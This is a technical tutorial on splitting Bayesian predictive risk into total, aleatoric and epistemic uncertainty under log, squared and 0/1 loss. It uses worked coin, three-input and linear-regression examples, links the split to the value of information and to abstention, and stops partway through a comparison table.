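# Splitting Bayesian predictive risk into total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and using the split to decide when to abstain

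## Loss, posterior and the two sources of uncertainty

A Bayesian forecaster puts a probability distribution over the unknown quantities that govern the outcomes, updates it with data, and averages over it to get a forecast. The same calculation also gives the predictive risk, which is the expected loss of the best available prediction. This risk comes from *aleatoric* uncertainty, the variation in outcomes that may remain even for someone who knows exactly how they are produced, and *epistemic* uncertainty, the forecaster's possible ignorance of how they are produced. *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal's (2016) Cambridge doctoral thesis, traces "aleatoric" to the Latin for a dice player and "epistemic" to the Greek for knowledge.

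Two coins show the difference. One has landed heads 500 times in a thousand flips. The other has never been flipped and may be badly bent. The sensible forecast for the next flip is 50% heads for both. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses nearly the same pair and observes that a thousand flips teach a person a great deal about the coin but leave the next flip just as random.

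The two forecasts differ after one more flip of each coin. Suppose that before any flips the forecaster treats every heads-probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If the next flip is heads, the forecast for the new coin rises from 50% to about 67%, while the forecast for the well-studied coin rises only to 50.05%.

A 50% forecast can also come from ignorance of a fixed fact. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili is at 50%, as with the coin, but can remove the uncertainty by checking a dictionary. Epistemic uncertainty need not be higher for forecasts near one half. In an example they borrow from Kull and Flach, a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may have a best estimate of 20% based on hardly any data.

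### The terms in symbols

The *input*, x, is whatever the forecaster knows about the case, such as a patient's scan. (For the coins there is no input.) The *outcome*, y, is the thing to predict. The *data*, D, are past observations, usually pairs of inputs and outcomes, though they need not be of the same kind as y. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who watches tosses of a fair coin to learn its bias. As the number of tosses grows, uncertainty about the bias shrinks towards zero while the total randomness in the record of tosses grows without limit, so noise in the data is different from uncertainty in the prediction.

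The *parameter*, θ, is the unknown quantity that would fix the probabilities of the outcomes if one knew it. The model supplies those probabilities as p(y | x, θ). For a coin, θ is the probability of heads; for a neural network it is the full set of weights. The forecaster starts with a *prior*, p(θ), and Bayes' rule turns it into the *posterior*, the distribution over θ after seeing the data:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

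With the flat prior above and h heads and t tails in the data, the coin's posterior is proportional to θ^h (1 − θ)^t. For the well-studied coin, about 95% of the probability lies between 0.47 and 0.53, while the new coin's posterior is still flat. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that the error in an estimated probability of heads shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times the data.

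The *predictive distribution* is the forecast itself, which one gets by averaging the model's probabilities over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

For a coin, the predictive probability of heads is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), which equals 1/2 for both the well-studied coin (501/1002) and the new one. Averaging over the posterior discards its width, so the predictive distribution alone is not enough to tell which coin it belongs to. Any account of where the uncertainty comes from therefore has to use the posterior.

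What counts as a good prediction depends on what mistakes cost. A *loss function*, ℓ(a, y), gives the cost of taking action a when the outcome turns out to be y. The action might be a guess at a category, a single number, or a whole probability distribution. The *expected loss*, or *risk*, of an action is its average loss over the possible outcomes, and the *Bayes action* is the one with the smallest expected loss under a given distribution. Under the predictive distribution that is

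a* = the a that minimises ∫ ℓ(a, y) p(y | x, D) dy

with a sum in place of the integral when the outcomes are categories.

The Bayes action is not always the one that suits the most likely outcome. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of disease after a screening test, and the loss is 10 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. Calling the patient healthy has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Raising the alarm has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it is the Bayes action even though the patient is four times as likely to be well as ill. Under squared error loss, the Bayes action is the mean of the predictive distribution. Under log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, the Bayes action is to report the predictive distribution unchanged. The 2025 conference version of *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* presents both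 results, which go back to work by Philip Dawid, and concludes that two people with different losses should not expect to measure uncertainty in the same way.

### Subjective risk and objective risk

The definition of expected loss leaves open which distribution to average over, and there are two candidates. *Subjective risk* averages over the model's own predictive distribution. *Objective risk* averages over p*(y | x), the real distribution of outcomes at that input:

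subjective risk of a = ∫ ℓ(a, y) p(y | x, D) dy

objective risk of a = ∫ ℓ(a, y) p*(y | x) dy

A forecaster can in principle compute the subjective risk, because it depends only on the model and the data. Computing the objective risk requires p*, which the forecaster does not know. The subjective risk of the Bayes action is the model's *total uncertainty*, T(x, D), and the objective risk of the same action is its *true risk*, T*(x).

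If a fair coin lands heads on its first three flips, a forecaster who started from a flat prior gives heads a probability of 4/5 on the next flip. If a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a right one has none, the Bayes action is to guess heads, with a subjective risk of 0.2 but an objective risk of 0.5. The calculation is correct, and such data are not unusual, since a fair coin gives three flips alike a quarter of the time. With so little data, the model's estimate of its own risk can easily be off by a factor of two or more.

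The two risks are still related, because the subjective risk is in effect the model's estimate of the objective risk. Each value of θ implies a risk for the chosen action, and the subjective risk is the average of these risks, weighted by the posterior. The 2025 version of *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that if the model is meant to approximate the real distribution, its total uncertainty is the estimate of its true risk with the smallest expected squared error under the posterior. This limits the result considerably, because an estimate can be optimal under the posterior and still be far from the truth. The paper therefore argues that models must be checked against an external source, such as a sensor or a human expert.

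More data often narrows the gap between the model's subjective risk and the real risk. If some value of θ reproduces the real distribution, then under fairly mild conditions the posterior concentrates around it and the two risks converge. If no value does, the model is *misspecified*, and the gap can persist however much data is added. Suppose a machine strictly alternates heads and tails, and a model treats the flips as independent tosses of the same coin. After a thousand flips, the model has a narrow posterior around one half and a subjective risk of 0.5 for either guess. Given the flip's number, though, the real risk of guessing heads is either 0 or 1, and more flips will leave the model's estimate near 0.5.

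That model's figure of 0.5 is right on average over many flips but wrong at every single flip. Machine learning researchers usually report risk as an average over both inputs and outcomes, which can be estimated from examples held back from training. Hüllermeier and Waegeman object that people mostly want to know the risk in an individual case. In their example, a patient cares how reliable a test result is for her, and she can't learn that from its reliability across all patients. Risk at a single input is harder to check, because we normally observe only one outcome for each input.

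### How the two words reached machine learning

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is much older than those terms. Helton and Oberkampf, quoted by Bickford Smith and colleagues, date the use of probability for both chance and lack of knowledge to the late 1600s. The terms became established in engineering risk analysis, and the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* published special issues on the distinction in 1996 and 2004.

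An American project from the same years shows why engineers wanted this distinction. Regulators asked how the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a deep repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico, would perform over 10,000 years. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how the analysts separated the disruptions that might strike the site over that period, which they treated as chance, from their own uncertainty about the values of many inputs to the calculation. Mixing the two would have hidden how much of the result depended on their limited knowledge.

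Engineers also noticed early that the labels depend partly on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. A National Academies panel that reviewed guidance on earthquake hazard agreed that the classification depends on the model of the earthquakes. Both kinds can affect the same quantity. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers know its statistics only from limited records, so there is also epistemic uncertainty about its distribution.

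The statistician Dennis Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Claude Shannon's entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. He measured the information an experiment provides by how much it is expected to reduce the entropy of the distribution over the parameter. Under log loss, this quantity, also called mutual information, is the epistemic part of predictive risk. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, list its uses in choosing priors, likelihoods and experimental designs. David MacKay in 1992, and Neil Houlsby and colleagues in 2011, used similar information measures to decide which data a learning algorithm should collect next. Lindley intended his measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision, which matters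 when it is used as a decision rule.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" were in occasional use in machine learning by the early 2010s and became common with work on neural networks around 2016 and 2017. Many networks randomly switch off units during training, and Gal's thesis showed that continuing to do this at prediction time gives approximate posterior samples with little computation. In a test with a noisy straight line, epistemic uncertainty fell and the noise estimate improved as the training set grew from 10 points to 10,000. Gal nonetheless avoided the popular synonyms "reducible" and "irreducible", because a more precise instrument can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too.

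*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gave the definitions that most later papers repeat. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise inherent in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, which enough data would remove. In the paper's street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty was high along object edges and for distant objects. Epistemic uncertainty was high where the image was hard to interpret, including on a footpath that the network failed to segment.

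Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty for use in decisions. They trained Bayesian neural networks on three small synthetic problems and collected new data either where epistemic uncertainty was largest or where total uncertainty was largest. After 150 rounds, the epistemic rule had the better test log-likelihood (higher is better) on two of the problems, at −1.79 against −1.92 and 1.18 against 0.57. The rules tied on the third because both kinds of uncertainty rose in the same places. This is modest evidence from toy problems, but it shows that the split can change which data a learner collects.

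Researchers have never quite agreed on how to use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, and Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace both terms.

### Predict, abstain or find out more

The source of the uncertainty makes no difference to a forecaster who must guess now, because the Bayes action depends only on the predictive distribution, which is the same for both coins. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians have often made this argument. But a forecaster can often decline to guess, or wait and learn something first, and then the source can matter.

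In the coin example, suppose a wrong guess has a loss of 1, a right guess 0, and declining to guess 0.4. Guessing has a subjective risk of 0.5 on either coin, so declining is better on both. Now suppose the forecaster can flip the coin once before deciding, for an added loss of 0.02. On the new coin, the side that comes up in the trial flip is two-thirds likely to come up again, so guessing that side has a risk of one third. Adding the 0.02 gives a total of about 0.35, which is better than declining. On the well-studied coin, the trial flip lowers the risk of guessing only from 0.5 to about 0.4995, so the forecaster should still decline.

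The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) advises that when missing knowledge makes a decision hard, more research or intelligence may be worth having first, if time and cost allow. When the problem is chance error in a detector, the main remedy is a more reliable detector or an independent method. The report adds that new information can also increase uncertainty by exposing unrecognised sources of it. In the first death in a car under assisted driving, in 2016, the vision system failed to distinguish the white side of a trailer from a bright sky. Gal suggests that a system able to detect its own uncertainty at that point could have alerted the driver to take over.

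Given a posterior and a loss, the forecaster must decide whether to predict, abstain or gather more information. The forecaster has to make this decision using subjective risks, although the objective risks determine the expected loss actually incurred.

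## Computing the split from a posterior and a loss

If a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a right one has none, total uncertainty is 0.5 for both coins. Splitting it requires the loss the forecaster would expect if they learned θ just before guessing. On the new coin, a forecaster who knew θ would call the likelier side and be wrong with probability θ or 1 − θ, whichever is smaller. With every θ equally plausible, that averages 0.25, so half of the expected loss comes from not knowing the coin's bias. On the well-studied coin, the same calculation gives about 0.487, so not knowing the bias accounts for only about 0.013.

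### The general formula

Fix an input x, and write R(a, θ) for the expected loss of action a if θ is the true parameter:

R(a, θ) = ∫ ℓ(a, y) p(y | x, θ) dy

The predictive distribution is the posterior average of p(y | x, θ), so the expected loss of a under the predictive distribution is the posterior average of R(a, θ). Total uncertainty is the smallest value that average can take:

T(x, D) = min_a ∫ R(a, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

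For the aleatoric part, reverse the order. Find the best action separately for each θ, and then average the losses:

A(x, D) = ∫ min_a R(a, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The epistemic part is the difference, E(x, D) = T(x, D) − A(x, D). The formulas assume that seeing the input x without its outcome does not change beliefs about θ, as is usual when a model describes only the outcomes given the inputs.

One can also get E directly, without subtracting. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, start from regret, the extra loss a forecaster suffers compared with someone who knows θ. If a* is the Bayes action under the predictive distribution, the posterior average of the regret is

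E(x, D) = ∫ [R(a*, θ) − min_a R(a, θ)] p(θ | D) dθ

This is T − A again, because the first term in the bracket averages to T and the second to A.

E is never negative, and the proof takes two lines:

min_a R(a, θ) ≤ R(a*, θ) for every θ, because a* is one of the actions the minimum ranges over.

Averaging both sides over the posterior gives A(x, D) ≤ T(x, D).

The argument works for any loss and any posterior for which the averages exist. By the same argument, E is zero exactly when a* is a best action at essentially every θ that the posterior allows.

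*On Experiments* (2025) generalizes the inequality by treating anything that carries information about θ as an experiment. The risk after any experiment lies between A, the risk after the most informative experiment, which reveals θ exactly, and T, the risk after the least informative, which reveals nothing. For the new coin, A is 0.25 and T is 0.5. The single trial flip of the previous section reduced the risk to one third, which is two-thirds of the way from T to A.

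Morris DeGroot reached the same inequality in 1962 by starting from a function that measures how uncertain a distribution is, rather than from a loss. He required the function to be non-negative, to be zero when the distribution is certain, and never to rise on average after an experiment. Bect and Zhu (2026) recount in *Uncertainty functionals revisited* that he proved the last requirement holds exactly when the function is concave, provided the unknown has finitely many possible values. Concave here means that a mixture of distributions is at least as uncertain as its components are on average. Bect and Zhu also give counterexamples showing that concavity is not enough when the number of possible values is infinite. The two-line proof for T avoids this problem because it compares losses and doesn't use concavity. A concave uncertainty formula that isn't derived from a loss needs further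 checks in the infinite case.

### The value of knowing θ

E is the most that a forecaster should pay, in units of loss, to learn θ before acting. Decision analysts call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. *Using social values in the prioritization of research*, an article on choosing ecological studies, credits it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, whose work on it dates from 1961. The usual formula has a utility u(a, θ) to maximise where a forecaster has a loss to minimise:

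EVPI = ∫ max_a u(a, θ) p(θ) dθ − max_a ∫ u(a, θ) p(θ) dθ

If u(a, θ) = −R(a, θ) and p(θ) is the posterior, the first term is −A and the second is −T, so the expression equals T − A. Conservation planners use the same calculation to decide when to stop monitoring a species and act.

An example from *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* helps show what this value depends on. A health authority will adopt a policy if it expects the policy to avert more than 500 strokes, so the net benefit of adopting it is the number averted minus 500, and the net benefit of doing nothing is zero. Suppose the policy would avert either 400 strokes or 1,000, with equal probability. The expected number is 700, so the authority adopts the policy, for an expected net benefit of 200. If the authority could learn the true number first, it would adopt the policy only if the number were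 1,000, and its expected net benefit would be half of 500, or 250. Learning the number is therefore worth 250 − 200 = 50 averted strokes.

Suppose the possibilities are 600 and 900. They still differ by 300 strokes, but the authority adopts the policy either way. Learning the true number therefore has no value, because information about θ is valuable only when it could change what the forecaster does.

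The guide adds that perfect information sets an upper limit on the value of any further research. In forecasting, that limit applies to data that are related to the outcome only through θ, such as earlier flips of the same coin. A forecaster who looks at the coin after it lands can remove all of T, including the aleatoric part.

In the health example, the authority chooses between two policies. *Value of Information*, a paper on research design in Bayesian statistics, notes that the decision can also be the choice of a point estimate. In that case, almost any new information about θ shifts the best action a little, so E is usually positive.

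### Closed forms for three common losses

Franc and Paplham do the minimisation by hand for squared, log and 0/1 loss. Each derivation takes only a few lines once R(a, θ) is in a convenient form.

Squared loss, (y − a)², applies when the outcome is a number. Let m(θ) and v(θ) be the mean and variance of y at the input x when θ is the true parameter. Then

R(a, θ) = v(θ) + (m(θ) − a)²

A forecaster who knows θ chooses a = m(θ) and still expects to lose v(θ). A forecaster who does not know it chooses the posterior average of m(θ), and expects to lose the average of v(θ) plus the average squared distance between m(θ) and its own mean. This gives

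T = variance of y under the predictive distribution

A = posterior average of v(θ)

E = posterior variance of m(θ)

The identity is the law of total variance. Engineers use the ratio E/T in a related problem, where it is called a Sobol' index. Bect and Zhu explain that a Sobol' index is the share of the variance in a calculation's output that one would expect to remove by learning one of its inputs. Here that input is θ.

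Under log loss the action is itself a probability distribution over outcomes, and

R(a, θ) = H[p(y | x, θ)] + KL(p(y | x, θ) ‖ a)

Here H[p] = −Σ p(y) log p(y) is Shannon's entropy, and KL(p ‖ a) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/a(y)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from reporting a when the outcomes follow p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when a = p. A forecaster who knows θ therefore reports p(y | x, θ) and expects to lose its entropy, while one who does not know θ reports the predictive distribution:

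T = H[p(y | x, D)]

A = posterior average of H[p(y | x, θ)]

E = posterior average of KL(p(y | x, θ) ‖ p(y | x, D))

This E is the mutual information between y and θ. Mutual information is symmetric, so the expected improvement in the forecast from learning θ equals Lindley's measure, the expected gain in knowledge of θ from seeing y. This symmetry does not hold for losses in general.

Under 0/1 loss the action is a guess at a category, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong. The expected loss of a guess is one minus its probability, so R(a, θ) = 1 − p(a | x, θ), and the best guess is the most probable category:

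T = 1 − max_y p(y | x, D)

A = 1 − posterior average of max_y p(y | x, θ)

E = posterior average of max_y p(y | x, θ) − max_y p(y | x, D)

### Three inputs worked through

This example has three inputs with yes/no outcomes, and θ is the probability of "yes" at each. At input 1, the forecaster is certain that θ = 0.5. The posterior gives equal probability to θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9 at input 2, and to θ = 0.6 and θ = 0.9 at input 3. For squared loss, "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, so m(θ) = θ and v(θ) = θ(1 − θ). Log loss uses base-2 logarithms, so it is in bits.

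| Input | Possible θ | Forecast of "yes" | Log loss, T / A / E | Squared loss, T / A / E | 0/1 loss, T / A / E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 / 0.469 / 0.531 | 0.25 / 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.5 / 0.1 / 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 or 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.811 / 0.720 / 0.091 | 0.1875 / 0.165 / 0.0225 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0 |

Under log loss, the forecast for input 2 is the average of 0.1 and 0.9, which is 0.5 and has an entropy of 1 bit. A forecaster who knew θ would face a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, each with an entropy of 0.469 bits, so A is 0.469 and E is 0.531. Because mutual information is symmetric, E should also equal the amount by which the outcome reduces uncertainty about θ. Before seeing an outcome, the forecaster has 1 bit of uncertainty about which value of θ is right. A "yes" raises the probability that θ = 0.9 from 0.5 to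 0.9, which leaves 0.469 bits. A "no" does the same for θ = 0.1. Either way, the reduction is 0.531 bits.

Inputs 1 and 2 have the same T under every loss because they have the same predictive distribution. The epistemic share of input 2's total is 53% under log loss, 64% under squared loss and 80% under 0/1 loss, even though the model and the posterior are the same. A statement that "most of the uncertainty is epistemic" is therefore incomplete without the loss.

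Input 3 has no epistemic uncertainty under 0/1 loss, even though the forecaster does not know whether θ is 0.6 or 0.9. The best guess is "yes" in both cases, so learning θ would not change it. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) makes a similar point about a forecaster who knows only that the probability of "yes" is above one half. That forecaster may be very unsure of the outcome but has no doubt about which guess to make. The result depends on which actions are available. If the forecaster could abstain from input 3 for a loss of 0.3, abstaining would be better when θ = 0.6, and E would rise from 0 to 0.05.

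All the numbers in the table are averages over the forecaster's own beliefs. Suppose the real probability of "yes" at input 3 is 0.6. Under log loss, the forecast of 0.75 then has a true risk of 1.049 bits, of which 0.971 is noise and 0.078 is regret. If the real probability is 0.9, the true risk is 0.574 bits, of which 0.469 is noise and 0.105 is regret. The model's values for risk, noise and regret (0.811, 0.720 and 0.091 bits) are the midpoints of these pairs, and the forecaster cannot know which of the two probabilities is the real one.

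If the real probability is 0.3, which the posterior rules out, the true regret is even larger, at 0.643 bits, or about seven times E. The proof that E is at least zero does not give an upper bound on the true regret.

Published values of mutual information also differ in units. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Input 2's epistemic part is 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats, so a threshold set in one unit needs converting before use in the other.

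### Proper scoring rules and Bregman divergences

Log loss and squared loss on a yes/no outcome are both proper scoring rules, since the forecast with the smallest expected loss is the true distribution. For any such rule, let h(q) be the expected loss of forecasting q when the outcomes really follow q. With log loss, h is the entropy. The function φ = −h is convex, and any convex function defines a *Bregman divergence*:

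B_φ(p, q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − ∇φ(q) · (p − q)

Here ∇φ(q) is the slope of φ at q. The divergence is the height of the curve at p above its tangent at q. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative.

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that the extra expected loss from forecasting q when the truth is p is B_φ(p, q). Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, use this to put the entropy and variance formulas on the same footing. Write p_θ for p(y | x, θ) and p̄ for the predictive distribution. Since E is the average regret of forecasting p̄ when the truth is p_θ,

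E = posterior average of B_φ(p_θ, p̄) = posterior average of φ(p_θ) − φ(p̄)

The slope term disappears in the second expression because the distributions p_θ average to p̄, so their average deviation from p̄ is zero. This leaves −A + T.

For log loss, the generator φ is Σ q(y) log q(y) and its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the *Brier score*, which sums the squared errors of the forecast probabilities over all categories, the generator is Σ q(y)² and the divergence is the squared distance between the two forecasts. With a yes/no outcome, the Brier score counts the same error once for "yes" and once for "no", so it is twice the squared loss in the table. Under the Brier score, input 2 has a total uncertainty of 0.5, of which 0.18 is aleatoric and 0.32 is epistemic.

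For a yes/no outcome, you can read E off a graph. With squared loss, the graph for input 2 shows the curve θ² and a straight line joining its points at θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9. At the midpoint, θ = 0.5, the line is at 0.41 and the curve is at 0.25, so the epistemic part is the gap of 0.16.

The same drawing explains the zero in the table. Guessing the likelier answer can also be scored as a probability forecast, though many different forecasts then tie for best. Apart from a constant, the generator of this score is the larger of θ and 1 − θ, which is a V with its point at one half. The values 0.6 and 0.9 are on the same arm of the V, so the line joining them lies along the curve and the gap is zero. The values 0.1 and 0.9 are on opposite arms, and the gap between the line and the point of the V is 0.4.

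Bickford Smith and colleagues, following Dawid, turn any loss into a proper scoring rule by assigning each forecast the loss of the Bayes action it leads to. E can therefore always be written in the Bregman form, as an expected divergence between whole distributions. It reduces to a divergence between the actions themselves only for some losses. The reduction works for squared loss, where the action is a mean and the divergence is a squared difference between means. Under absolute error the best action is a median and, as Alamri and colleagues note, the reduction fails, so one computes T and A separately and subtracts A from T to get E.

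*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) reaches the same expression from DeGroot's work and calls it "statistical information". There the forecaster starts with only the overall frequency of "yes" and learns the probability for each case, rather than a model parameter. The formula measures the value of whatever one chooses to reveal to the forecaster, so calling the result epistemic depends on θ being what the forecaster does not know.

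Some published measures with similar names do not equal T − A. Hofman and colleagues derive the version above but recommend another, in which the forecaster reports a random draw from the posterior instead of reporting the predictive distribution. Under log loss, that measure gives 1.268 bits for input 2, which is more than T.

### Linear regression with known noise

Bayesian linear regression is a case where every term has an exact formula and the input matters. Suppose y = θ₀ + θ₁x plus normally distributed noise with a known variance σ². Give the intercept θ₀ and the slope θ₁ independent normal priors. The posterior is then also normal, with variances s₀₀ and s₁₁ for the intercept and slope and covariance s₀₁. Under squared loss, the closed form above gives

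A = σ²

E = s₀₀ + 2x s₀₁ + x² s₁₁

T = σ² + s₀₀ + 2x s₀₁ + x² s₁₁

For example, let σ² = 1, let both priors have mean 0 and variance 1, and take ten observations, five at x = −1 and five at x = 1. Each parameter has a prior precision of 1 (precision is one over the variance), and the data add 10 to each, so both posterior variances are 1/11. The posterior covariance is zero because the inputs sum to zero. So E = (1 + x²)/11, which is about 0.09 at x = 0, 0.18 at x = 1, 0.91 at x = 3 and 9.2 at x = 10, while A stays at 1.

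E grows with distance from the data because an error in the slope shifts the line more at distant inputs. E exceeds the noise beyond about x = 3.2. With a hundred observations at the same two inputs, E is (1 + x²)/101, which is only 1 at x = 10.

When the noise variance is known, the posterior variances, and therefore E, depend on where the observations were made and how many there were, but not on the observed values of y. Suppose the real relationship is y = x² plus noise, and the observations average 1 at both inputs. The fitted line is then flat at about 0.91, and nothing in the data suggests a curve. At x = 5, E is 2.4, but the true regret is about 580, the squared distance between the forecast and the real mean of 25.

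Franc and Paplham let the noise vary with the input. The true line is 0.5x + 1, the inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². The aleatoric part is then 2.66 at x = 0, in the middle of the data, and only 0.1 at x = −8, where there is almost never an observation. The epistemic part is larger at x = −8 than at x = 0. Even if the slope's posterior variance were only 0.1, the slope alone would add 6.4 to E at x = −8. Total uncertainty can therefore be large at an input with little noise.

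In this example the model's A equals the true noise at every input because, as Franc and Paplham point out, the model starts with the correct noise variance. A model that also has to estimate the noise can be wrong about both parts.

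## Choosing the loss and the measure of epistemic uncertainty

At input 3 in the three-input example, E is positive under log loss. It is zero under 0/1 loss because the best guess is the same for both possible values of θ. A forecaster who relies on the wrong value can waste effort.

Suppose there is an input 4, where θ is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.55, and the forecaster can learn θ at only one of inputs 3 and 4. By mutual information, learning θ is more than twelve times as valuable at input 3 (0.091 bits) as at input 4 (0.007 bits). But if the forecaster only has to guess the outcome, learning θ at input 3 doesn't help, while learning it at input 4 cuts the chance of a wrong guess from 50% to 45%.

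### Matching the loss to the task

Total uncertainty can also mislead when it comes from the wrong loss, but only with three or more categories. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* that for a yes/no outcome, the usual losses all rank inputs the same way by total uncertainty. This is because each version of T depends only on how close the forecast is to one half.

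With three categories, entropy and the chance of a wrong guess can rank forecasts differently. A forecast of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an entropy of 1 bit, and its best guess is wrong 50% of the time. A forecast of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a higher entropy, 1.37 bits, but its best guess is wrong only 40% of the time. A forecaster who must abstain on one of the two and uses entropy to choose will answer the one with the higher chance of a wrong guess.

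Hofman and colleagues prove a general version of this point for *selective prediction*, in which a model declines the inputs it is least sure of. A tester plots the average loss on the remaining inputs at every level of rejection and measures the area under the curve. The expected area is smallest when the model rejects the inputs with the highest expected loss first. T, computed with the tester's loss, is the model's estimate of this expected loss. The proof concerns the true expected loss, so it doesn't guarantee that rejecting inputs in order of T works well if the model's estimates are poor.

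Hofman and colleagues tested this with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on CoverType, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. They scored it with log loss, the Brier score and 0/1 loss. The matching version of T worked best each time, and the gap was widest for 0/1 loss, which counts wrong predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the choice made little difference because the uncertainty about any one image mostly involves only a few categories. They also question the common use of such curves to evaluate epistemic measures, since the curves reward good estimates of total loss.

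### Curvature

Log loss and squared loss can rank epistemic uncertainty differently even for a yes/no outcome, because their generators have different curvature. Write u for the probability of "yes" under a given θ, and μ for its posterior mean. E is the average of φ(u) minus φ(μ). Near μ, the generator is approximately

φ(u) ≈ φ(μ) + φ′(μ)(u − μ) + ½ φ″(μ)(u − μ)²

The middle term averages to zero, which leaves

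E ≈ ½ φ″(μ) Var(u)

For squared loss, φ(u) = u² and φ″ = 2, so E is exactly the variance. For log loss, φ″(u) = 1/(u(1 − u)), so in nats

mutual information ≈ Var(u) / (2μ(1 − μ))

At input 3 the variance is 0.0225 and μ is 0.75, so the approximation gives 0.06 nats, or 0.087 bits. The exact value is 0.091 bits. At input 2, where the two possible probabilities are much further apart, the approximation gives 0.46 bits and the exact value is 0.53 bits.

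The factor that multiplies the variance is 2 when μ is 0.5, about 5.6 when μ is 0.1 and about 50 when μ is 0.01. If θ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.11, the variance is the same as at input 4, where the candidates are 0.45 and 0.55, but mutual information is 0.037 bits, about five times as large. This extra weight makes sense if errors near 0 and 1 have serious consequences. For a serious disease, 1% and 11% may call for different treatment, while 45% and 55% probably call for the same one.

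Alamri and colleagues give exact limits on how far the two measures can differ. If every plausible probability lies between ε and 1 − ε, mutual information in nats is at least twice the variance and at most the variance divided by 2ε(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, it lies between 2 and about 5.6 times the variance. The choice between them therefore matters most for nearly certain forecasts, which are common in accurate classifiers.

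With more than two categories, the approximation becomes a sum with one term for each category. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive it as

mutual information ≈ ½ Σ Var(p_k) / μ_k

where p_k is the probability of category k under a given θ and μ_k is its mean. They use the separate terms to see which categories the model is unsure about. Variance alone does this badly for rare categories, because it can never exceed μ_k(1 − μ_k). For a category with a mean probability of 0.01, the variance is at most about 0.01, however much the posterior draws disagree.

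Toure and Stephens ran their main test on 39,970 photographs of the retina, which doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. A missed severe case can lead to loss of sight, while a false alarm leads only to another examination. They trained a Bayesian network, took 30 posterior draws for each image, and deferred to a doctor the images with the most epistemic uncertainty about the severe grades. They measured how often the network classified severe cases as mild, across all levels of deferral. Choosing images by their uncertainty about the severe grades lowered this rate by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance. They counted only missed severe cases, so a measure restricted to the severe grades suited the task better than one that treated all grades alike.

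The approximation can be inaccurate when the draws are far apart. Toure and Stephens suggest comparing the next term of the expansion with the one they keep, and distrusting the result when the ratio is above 0.3. This check relies on skewness, so it cannot detect errors in symmetric cases. If θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the ratio is zero, but the approximation gives 0.5 nats where the exact value is 0.69.

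### Posterior means and posterior draws

The true regret under log loss is KL(p* ‖ q), where p* is the real distribution of outcomes and q is the forecast. Since p* is unknown, any computable measure must substitute another distribution for it. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) generates a family of measures by replacing each of p* and q with either the posterior mean or a draw from the posterior. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues, 2025) is a conference version of that paper. The table gives the values in bits for two of the inputs.

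| Stand-in for the truth | Forecast | Measure under log loss | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | Mean | Mutual information | 0.531 | 0.091 |
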